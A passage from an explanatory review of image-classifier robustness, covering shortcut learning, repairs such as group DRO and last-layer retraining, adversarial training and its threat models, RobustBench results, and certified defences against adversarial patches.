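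They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal direction, the *participation ratio* is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Samples that vary equally in five directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of exactly 5. For each CIFAR-10 class, a standard network's samples had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs had a ratio of about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave an estimate of about 20 dimensions for the photographs.

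Salvatore and colleagues call this difference *exponential misalignment*. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so there should be exponentially more images that the network confidently classifies as cats than images that people would. The samples look like noise to a person. The researchers regard matching human perception as a simpler version of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. They think that accepting networks' reliance on non-robust features means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision.

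They explain adversarial examples geometrically. If the images that a network counts as "cat" spread through nearly every dimension, any picture of a dog will be close to one of them. They predicted that these sets would have fewer dimensions in more robust networks, and found this pattern across 18 networks. The ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust network, which classified about 70% of pictures correctly under attack. For a few classes with even lower ratios, such as 80 for deer and 140 for horses, the samples began to look like the animals.

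### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

The correlation across the 18 networks doesn't show that dimension determines robustness. Nearly all of these networks had some form of adversarial training, which could have increased robustness and reduced the dimension separately. Robustness itself could also reduce the dimension.

The way the researchers took their samples makes this second possibility quite likely. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072, or about 3,063 when estimated from a million samples, the number they used. The standard network's figure is almost exactly the same. A standard network classifies noise as a cat after only a tiny change, so the samples are still mostly the noise that the search started from. A robust network requires a larger change, which replaces more of the noise and lowers the ratio. The measured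 dimension may therefore depend largely on how much the search had to change the noise, which is close to what robustness means.

CLIP's results are consistent with this. Its samples had a ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528 whether the target text was "a photo of a bedroom" or meaningless typing. If the ratio mainly reflected what the network had learned about bedrooms, we might expect it to differ between the two. A search that started from plain colours would begin with far less variation and could give a much lower ratio for the same network.

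The comparison with people has a similar problem. The researchers measured all the images that a network accepts, but for people they measured only real photographs. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat with a little random noise added, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 directions, so strictly speaking, the set of images that people accept also has full dimension. Its volume is probably far smaller than that of the network's set, given how the networks' samples look, but the participation ratio doesn't measure volume.

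Salvatore and colleagues do derive a causal link in a toy model. They represent a class as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions, and calculate its distance from a random point. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance, for a total of

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

plus a smaller amount if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. With $D = 3072$, the squared distance falls from about 500 when $d$ is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has every dimension.

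In this model, adding dimensions brings the class closer, but a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels can move a picture by at most 1.7, so high dimension alone would leave the class about four times too far away. The set's shape and volume must also matter, and the toy model assumes both.

The researchers also argue that non-robust features can't be the whole explanation, because robust networks shrink the entire set and don't just ignore particular features. This isn't a strong objection to Ilyas and colleagues, because both accounts predict the same correlation. If a network stops responding to thousands of faint patterns, a search starting from noise will have to build something larger and more visible before the network classifies the image as a cat, so the samples will contain less noise.

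Salvatore and colleagues only compared existing networks, none of which had been trained to have a lower dimension. A direct test would reduce the dimension without adversarial training and measure whether robustness improves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a similar test of a different proposed cause, *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap, so that a small change to an input can disturb many features at once. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa.

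## What changing the data or the objective repairs

If the training images or the loss make a classifier rely on the background, changing them while keeping the same network should reduce that reliance. We can therefore use methods for repairing shortcuts to test what caused them. A successful repair doesn't prove that the part it changed was the only cause, because if a failure needs two causes, removing either one will fix it.

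### Balancing the pictures

Many of these experiments use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images in each class.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made versions of the data set that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version with the ordinary loss. They tested each network on pictures with land or water backgrounds, and on the same birds against plain grey.

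| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, land and water | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Balancing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 91.9% with the same network and loss, so the mix of pictures was one cause of the failure. Even discarding pictures can help. Kirichenko and colleagues report an earlier result in which a network trained on a random subset with equal-sized groups reached 89.1%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on the whole set. The smallest group has 56 pictures, so that subset contained at most 224 of the 4,795.

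### Minimising the largest group loss

Engineers can also keep all the pictures and change the objective. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss over all pictures with the largest average loss in any group:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest loss, training concentrates on them, however few they are. A low value of this objective, like high worst-group accuracy, protects against any change in the groups' proportions. Engineers need a group label for every training picture to use it.

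Sagawa and colleagues compared the two objectives on Waterbirds and on the celebrity photographs. They repeated the comparison with two kinds of strong *regularisation*, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One was a much larger penalty on the size of the weights, and the other was stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test pictures.

| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | Celebrities, average loss | Celebrities, group DRO |
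|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Large weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the new objective made no difference on the celebrity photographs. The networks had fitted essentially every training picture, so the loss was close to zero in every group. The average and the maximum of the group losses were therefore also close to zero, and a network that satisfied one objective satisfied the other. Sagawa and colleagues say the two objectives perform similarly in this setting, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points better. One possible reason is that the two objectives weight the groups differently early in training, before the network has memorised the exceptions, and so lead to different rules.

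Regularisation without the new objective reduced accuracy on the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues increased the weight penalty 10,000-fold on Waterbirds, the network could no longer memorise the exceptions, and misclassifying them gave a lower average loss. Worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training pictures. With group DRO and the same penalty, it was 97.5% on the training pictures and 84.6% on new ones.

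The best results therefore needed both changes. A corrected objective has little effect if the network can satisfy it by memorising the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land. The designers want a low expected loss on this group, and the loss on memorised pictures is a poor estimate of it. Even with the large penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues proposed allowing for this gap by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant that engineers choose. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.13 for the waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the landbirds on land, so training has to push the small group's loss lower.

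The repair also lowers average accuracy. With early stopping, group DRO averaged 93.2% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on the celebrity photographs, compared with 97.3% and 94.8% for ordinary training with standard settings. Some loss is expected, because the test average still reflects the training set's proportions, and the background is useful there.

### Retraining only the last layer

In the earlier table, the networks correctly classified about 94% of birds against plain grey, however strongly the background had matched the bird in training. Even the network trained without exceptions could tell the birds apart without the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This resembles the weighted sum of cues in the cows and camels example, with too much weight on the background.

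If the network already extracts the bird's features, engineers may only need to change how it weighs them. A classifier's last layer multiplies the features from earlier layers by weights and adds them up. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced only this layer, training the new one on a small held-out set of pictures with equal numbers from each group.

Retraining only the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity photographs. The reported figures for group DRO, which changes the whole network and needs group labels for all the training pictures, are 91.4% and 88.9%. Much of the failure on these two data sets was therefore in how the final layer weighted the features.

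The networks may have learned about birds from ImageNet, on which they were first trained. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit above a more complex image. A new last layer could recover the complex feature almost perfectly when the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, but not when the digit always matched and the complex image was a car or truck.

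Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found a clearer failure in a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs. The small photographs had four added cues, such as a coloured tint and a border, each matching the label 95% of the time. The network's worst-group accuracy was zero. Retraining only its last layer, on pictures with the added cues randomised, raised that to 19.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. The original network had apparently not learned to extract much information about the animals. In a version of Waterbirds with a network already trained on ImageNet, the same two repairs gave worst-group accuracies of 95.7% and 98.2%.

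Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures repainted in other styles. On images whose texture and shape conflicted, the share of the network's decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on repainted pictures reached 81.4%, so retraining the last layer produced only part of the effect.

### Rules that hold in every environment

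*Invariant risk minimisation*, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses differences between sources of data instead of group labels. Engineers divide the training pictures into *environments*, such as different hospitals, between which they expect spurious correlations to vary. Training then looks for features that have the same relationship with the label everywhere. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, summarise the condition as keeping

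$$\mathbb{E}_e[\,y \mid f(x)\,]$$

the same in every environment $e$, where $f(x)$ stands for the features. In Colored MNIST, colour matched the label more often in one training set than in the other, so red digits had a different expected label in each. Shape was equally reliable in both. The condition rules out colour and allows shape, although colour predicts the training labels better.

Turning this idea into a reliable method has been much harder. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a simple model and finds that the objective can often be expected to do no better than ordinary training. Under mild conditions, there is a solution that meets the constraints using only unstable features and has a lower training loss than the best stable rule, so training will select it. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues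 found that the practical version, which simplifies the original condition, can miss stable features even in very simple problems. It can also do worse than ordinary training in new environments, and it is very sensitive to which examples are sampled.

Huh and Baidya blame the formulation and propose keeping the expected features for each label, $\mathbb{E}_e[f(x) \mid y]$, constant across environments, instead of the expected label for each set of features. They report near-optimal results on image problems. All these versions can only reject a cue whose relationship with the label differs between environments, so dividing X-rays by hospital would not help them reject chest tubes, which every hospital uses.

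### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but ordinary photographs can contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, the car pictures described earlier, to test repairs on images with two shortcuts. The background and the added object each match the type of car (city or country) 95% of the time. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

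The researchers trained networks using group DRO with labels for one cue or both. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training set to pictures with misleading cues.

| Training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
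| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labels for the background made the network rely much less on the background but more than doubled its drop in accuracy when the object was misleading. Labels for the object had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues named this pattern after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up as soon as the player hits one.

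Alavi explains how this can happen without any extra weight on the remaining shortcut. In the cows and camels example, shape had a weight of 2.20 and background 2.94. Suppose the images also have a watermark that is as reliable as the background, and so has the same weight. When only the watermark misleads, the score for the correct answer is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20, and the classifier is right because the background cancels out the watermark. If engineers remove its reliance on the background, the score falls to 2.20 − 2.94, or about −0.75, and the classifier is wrong. When both cues mislead, the same change improves the score from −3.69 to −0.75. Alavi proves that, in this kind of linear model, removing reliance on another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can harm particular groups. This fits the last column of the UrbanCars table, where every repair reduced the drop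 when both cues misled.

Alavi then added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Randomising the backgrounds during training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Li and colleagues also found a natural watermark shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have Chinese text across the middle, and adding similar text to all the test pictures cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on repainted pictures, to reduce reliance on texture, increased the watermark's effect on the "carton" class from 30 to 36 points. The class has only 50 test pictures, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, and the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

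Their own method trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut, using pictures with that cue altered, and another classifier sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars it reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Engineers can use it without labeling individual pictures, but they have to know which shortcuts to alter.

### How the methods rank now

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observed in 2024 that researchers rarely compared their methods with relevant alternatives, and that the methods assumed different information about the shortcuts. Two studies from 2026 compare several methods under common conditions, but their rankings differ.

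Alavi's November comparison starts with networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a set of pictures in which the location predicts the class. *Just Train Twice* trains a second network with more weight on the pictures the first one got wrong.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Celebrities | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% |
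| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% |
| ShortcutProbe (no group labels) | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% |
| Alavi's method, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | not available | not available |
| Alavi's method, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% |

Alavi's method looks for possible shortcuts in the network's mistakes, edits them in the training images, and retrains the network. It came first on Waterbirds and UrbanCars when it could use ready-made operations for swapping the background or object exactly, which exist because researchers assembled those images from separate parts. With edits from an image generator, which is closer to what engineers would have in practice, it did worse than last-layer retraining on three of the four data sets. Many of the generator's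 edits left the background essentially unchanged.

Editing the wrong thing can be worse than not editing. In the version of Waterbirds with a watermark, Alavi randomised only the backgrounds, and in 5% of the training pictures replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The watermark usually still matched the label on those pictures while the bird did not, so using the watermark helped the model fit the training labels.

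In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender tested repairs with far less data. They trained networks from scratch, usually on 800 pictures with only eight in each minority group. Last-layer retraining brought only moderate gains. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* had the highest average accuracy over the groups on six of nine data sets. This method alters each picture until the biased network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

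On celebrity photographs where a watermark was correlated with smiling, this method raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6%, compared with 57.5% for last-layer retraining and 56.3% for group DRO. But the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert and gave the method information the others lacked. Bender is one of the method's inventors. Last-layer retraining had to reuse 32 pictures from the original training set, although it works better on pictures the network hasn't already fitted. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training pictures, the two methods scored almost the same, at 83.9% and 82.7%.

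The rankings therefore depend heavily on the network and data available to each method. Last-layer retraining is a good choice when the network already extracts the core feature and engineers have enough balanced examples. When either is missing, methods that create new examples have an advantage, if someone can check those examples. Scores are harder to compare across papers, since ordinary training alone gives anywhere from 60% to 75% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds.

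### Someone has to say which cue is spurious

Group DRO and last-layer retraining get this information from group labels, and invariant risk minimisation gets it from the choice of environments. Alavi's method needs edits known to preserve the class, and counterfactual knowledge distillation needs the teacher. The fine-tuning on SpuriVerse described earlier used examples of cues that people had already identified as misleading.

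The training pictures alone can't show which feature a classifier should use. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on Waterbirds to recognise the background instead of the bird, which makes the bird the spurious feature. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, both tasks would have the same pictures divided into the same two classes, and no method could tell from them which task the engineers intended. Alavi shows formally that two accounts of how the data arose can fit the training distribution equally well but differ on which feature is stable.

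Some methods train without group labels, but engineers often still use those labels to choose the settings. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) shows how much this helps one such method, Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, the method's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, the figures were 81.1% and 40.6%.

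Automatic labelling is not yet a dependable substitute. Delzer and Bender used a program that groups pictures by their heat maps, so a person can identify the groups where the network relied on the wrong cue. The program failed to produce usable labels for four of their nine data sets. Most minority groups in their validation sets also had only two pictures, too few to choose settings reliably even with correct labels.

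### Treating labels as evidence

Ordinary training treats the labelled pictures as if they defined the category, but a system could instead treat them as evidence of the category people have in mind. Given the dumbbell pictures, such a system would look for every feature that could distinguish the class and might find two: metal with knobs on the ends, and flexed arms. It would keep both as possible meanings of "dumbbell".

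A picture of a bare arm fits one meaning of "dumbbell" but not the other. The system could answer "don't know" or ask its designers which feature they meant. If it had to choose between "dumbbell" and "spaceship", it could answer "dumbbell" with a warning. Designers could set how cautious it should be according to how harmful a mistake would be.

This works less well for adversarial examples. A system might detect that a picture of a panda has an unusual fine pattern, but the pictures alone don't determine whether people would want that pattern to change the label. Determining that requires some information about which pictures people consider the same.

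The dumbbell example also assumes that the system divides pictures much as people do. It might instead separate "hand holding a metal handle" from "knobs" and "forearm", or find hundreds of edge patterns with no simple description, and its question would then make little sense to the designers. The system could notice that a picture is unusual without using human concepts, but every new picture is unusual in some way, so it would still need some idea of what people care about to decide which differences to ask about.

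Lee and colleagues' method, *Diversify and Disambiguate*, puts a similar idea into practice without requiring the system to name its concepts. It uses one network with several final layers, called heads. Each head must classify the labelled pictures correctly, but training also pushes the heads towards different rules on a second, unlabelled set in which the cues come apart. The objective is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i)$$

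$L(f_i)$ is the ordinary loss of head $i$ on the labelled pictures. $I$ is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. $R$ discourages a head from giving nearly every unlabelled picture the same label. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could use the same cue as another and give the opposite answer. Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of cows on pasture, cows on sand, camels on pasture and camels on sand. A head that uses the animal and one that uses the background agree on half the pictures, and knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that always give opposite answers have mutual information of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, the same as two identical heads.

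People then choose between the heads by labelling a few of the pictures the heads disagree on most. For cows and camels, one labelled picture of a cow on sand would be enough.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in the labelled training pictures. With two heads and 16 extra labels, worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained networks. The method did better with four extra labels than last-layer retraining with 128, though it also had the unlabelled pictures. On the standard celebrity photographs it reached 55.0%, well below the 81.1% that Just Train Twice achieved with settings chosen using group labels.

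The unlabelled pictures provide much of the guidance that would otherwise have to come from a human-like set of concepts. Lee and colleagues note that the pictures can be seen as specifying which differences between rules matter most. If the unlabelled set contained no cows on sand or camels on pasture, the animal and background rules would give the same answers on all of it, and the training objective would not reward separating them.

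## Training for robustness and the problem of choosing its target

*Adversarial training*, which produced the robust networks in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, applies the idea behind group DRO to single pictures. It minimises the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make, rather than the loss on the worst group. Engineers don't need group labels for this, but they must decide which changes the attacker may make.

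### A game between attacker and trainer

The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \ell(\theta; (x+\delta,\, y))\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $\mathcal{S}$ is the threat model, the set of allowed changes. The formula describes a game in which the trainer first chooses $\theta$, and the attacker then picks, for each picture, the allowed change with the highest loss. The trainer wants parameters that keep the loss low even after these changes.

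Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent*. The method starts from a random allowed change, repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that exceeds the limit. The network then trains on the altered pictures with their original labels. To check the approximation, the researchers started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures per data set. The searches for each picture ended at very similar losses, which suggests that a much worse change would be hard to find this way but doesn't rule one out.

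The label $y$ in the formula stays the same whatever $\delta$ is, so by choosing $\mathcal{S}$, engineers declare that every picture within the limit belongs to the same class as the original. People have to supply this information, as they do group labels. The set $\mathcal{S}$ is part of the design specification, and it stands in for the set of all changes that don't change the true class, which nobody has written down. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set that "captures perceptual similarity between images". They used a limit on how much each pixel value may change, and said that finding better measures was important future work.

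### What the RobustBench leaderboard measures

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of networks that resist small changes. The table combines its figures from May 2026 with two from a copy of the leaderboard made in late 2020. The limits on the changes are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Data set and limit | Network | Ordinary pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
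| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Best in May 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | Best in May 2026 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Both leading networks in May 2026 came from papers first released in 2023 or 2024, so progress had slowed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the paper by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues behind the CIFAR-10 leader, calls the problem simple, long-studied and still unsolved.

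The last column gives the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks. A better attack could lower the figure. In a demonstration on 50 pictures, one network scored 58% against a simple attack and 52% against a version of AutoAttack that needs less computation. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that involve randomness or hide the gradient from the attacker, because these often make successful attacks harder to find without making the network much more robust. If a stronger attack lowers a network's score, they replace the old score with the new one.

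Some networks come with a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given picture can alter their answer. The share of pictures with such a proof is the network's *certified accuracy*. Accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

Neither number covers changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but drivers would want a car's camera to work in fog.

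### Pixel distance and what people see

A pixel limit leaves out many changes that people would ignore. The toaster sticker changed some pixels by far more than 8 levels but left the banana untouched. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the simpler example of moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, but wherever black meets white, the shift changes a pixel by 255 levels.

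Raising the limit on how far an image can change to include more changes that people would ignore also lets in changes they would not ignore. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise to the original photograph until it differed from the original by the same distance, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. The noise was imperceptible, but any limit on this distance that allows it also allows the pineapple.

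Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. We could then take one labelled picture from each class and give any new picture the label of the nearest one, without ever making a mistake. So engineers can't write down exactly the right $\mathcal{S}$ before solving the classification problem.

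### Digits that change while the answer stays fixed

Tramèr and colleagues also tested what happens when the limit is too large. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Some networks resist changes of up to 0.4 to every pixel in these images. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest training picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, then changed the original's pixels to match it as closely as the limit permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

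At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones. The researchers gave the same pictures to a network that had been proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the ordinary test digits under any change within 0.4. On the program's pictures, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep answering "3" even after someone had turned the 3 into a 5.

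On pictures where a change within the 0.3 limit had altered people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with that same limit never did. Those percentages come from few pictures, since only about a fifth of the program's changes altered people's answers at that limit. But the researchers also trained a series of networks with different limits and found that networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less.

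A network can ignore such large changes and still recognise ordinary digits because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, it relies on features that are *too* robust. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains so after pixel changes of 0.4, though it is presumably a poor clue for handwriting in general. Training against large pixel changes can push a network towards this spurious feature because those changes destroy the shape of the digit. Adding small rotations and shifts during training reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

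A change of 0.4 is 102 brightness levels, far more than the 8 allowed on CIFAR-10. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image task where anyone had achieved robustness at such large limits. They cite work in which changes of 25 levels reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, so 8 levels may be small enough to leave nearly every label correct. The experiment is better evidence against raising the limit than against the current one. Still, MNIST networks trained with limits below 0.1, or about 25 levels, were already worse than the ordinary network on the altered digits.

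### Starting from a real attacker

Gilmer and colleagues think that research meant to make systems secure should start with what an attacker wants and can do. They surveyed well over fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed the attacker is given a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system where an attacker would face these limits and found no convincing example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or tilt the video as long as viewers can still follow it. A spammer who sends images can design them from scratch. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works every time and requires no knowledge of neural networks.

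They also describe a *test set attack*, in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Some defences make classifiers more vulnerable to this attack. The network listed for Mądry and colleagues in the table gets 12.86% of ordinary pictures wrong, about two and a half times the error rate of the ordinary network.

Whether this robustness justifies the lost accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on how often attackers appear. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defence was preferable to no defence only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker who kept to the assumed rules. The same calculation for the best CIFAR-10 network of May 2026 gives about 1.5%, because it loses only 1.1 points on ordinary pictures. This kind of robustness now sacrifices much less accuracy, but its benefit still depends on the attacker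 keeping to the pixel limit. Gilmer and colleagues went beyond the limit when they attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which had withstood every attack within it. When they changed only background pixels that were not next to the digit, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the picture also worked, typically within six tries.

The best argument for keeping the pixel limit is that it makes a very easy test. Gilmer and colleagues report that the researchers who introduced it meant it as a toy problem that was simple to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* makes the case from computer security. Carlini says the attack is no real threat, since nobody gains anything by making a network label a cat "guacamole", but any five-year-old can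 tell the two apart, and after some 9,000 papers networks still can't do so reliably under attack. The test is also unusually easy to run, because the attacker can use the same gradients that trained the network, yet researchers often get it wrong. Carlini took a defence from a leading security conference, changed one character of the code so that the search ran in the opposite direction, and cut the defence's accuracy under attack to 5%.

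These positions can be reconciled. If the limit is small enough to preserve the true class, a person would ignore every change within it, so a network that fails the test can't be robust in the wider sense. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness, as the fog and the random lines show. Engineers go wrong when they train directly on the test's set of changes and treat the score as a measure of security.

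### Certified defences against patches

For patches, researchers can choose an $\mathcal{S}$ that allows any pattern inside one square of limited size, anywhere in the picture, which is closer to what a real attacker might do. *PatchCleanser*, a 2022 method that much later work builds on, gives a guarantee for this set and works with any classifier. It covers parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks, arranged so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is.

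Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, use 36 masks and describe the procedure as follows:

1. Classify the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If the answer never changes, return it.
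3. If no dissenting answer survives, return the majority answer.

To certify a test picture, engineers take the clean version and check that the classifier labels it correctly under each mask alone and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in total. If it does, the procedure will still return the correct label after an attacker adds a patch, whatever the patch looks like. Once a mask hides the patch, the picture is identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly and continues to do so under any second mask. If a different first mask leads to a wrong label, the procedure rejects that label in the second step, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.

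*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PatchCleanser at 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture, or 59.0% against a 3% patch. Certified accuracy is guaranteed against every possible patch of that size, so it is a stronger result than a similar score against a fixed set of attacks. The guarantee doesn't cover two patches at once, so it doesn't apply to the several separate stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign.

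The certificate is also limited to clean pictures, but a camera in use may receive one that already has a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that existing masking methods can never certify a picture on which a patch has changed the classifier's answer. The classifier answers "speed limit" when the patch is showing and "stop" when a mask hides it, so the answers can't all agree, as certification requires. PatchCleanser may still return "stop", but the car can't know that this answer is guaranteed. Zhou and colleagues' method avoids this problem by using up to four masks at a time, and reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on patched ImageNet pictures when the patch is 16 pixels wide.

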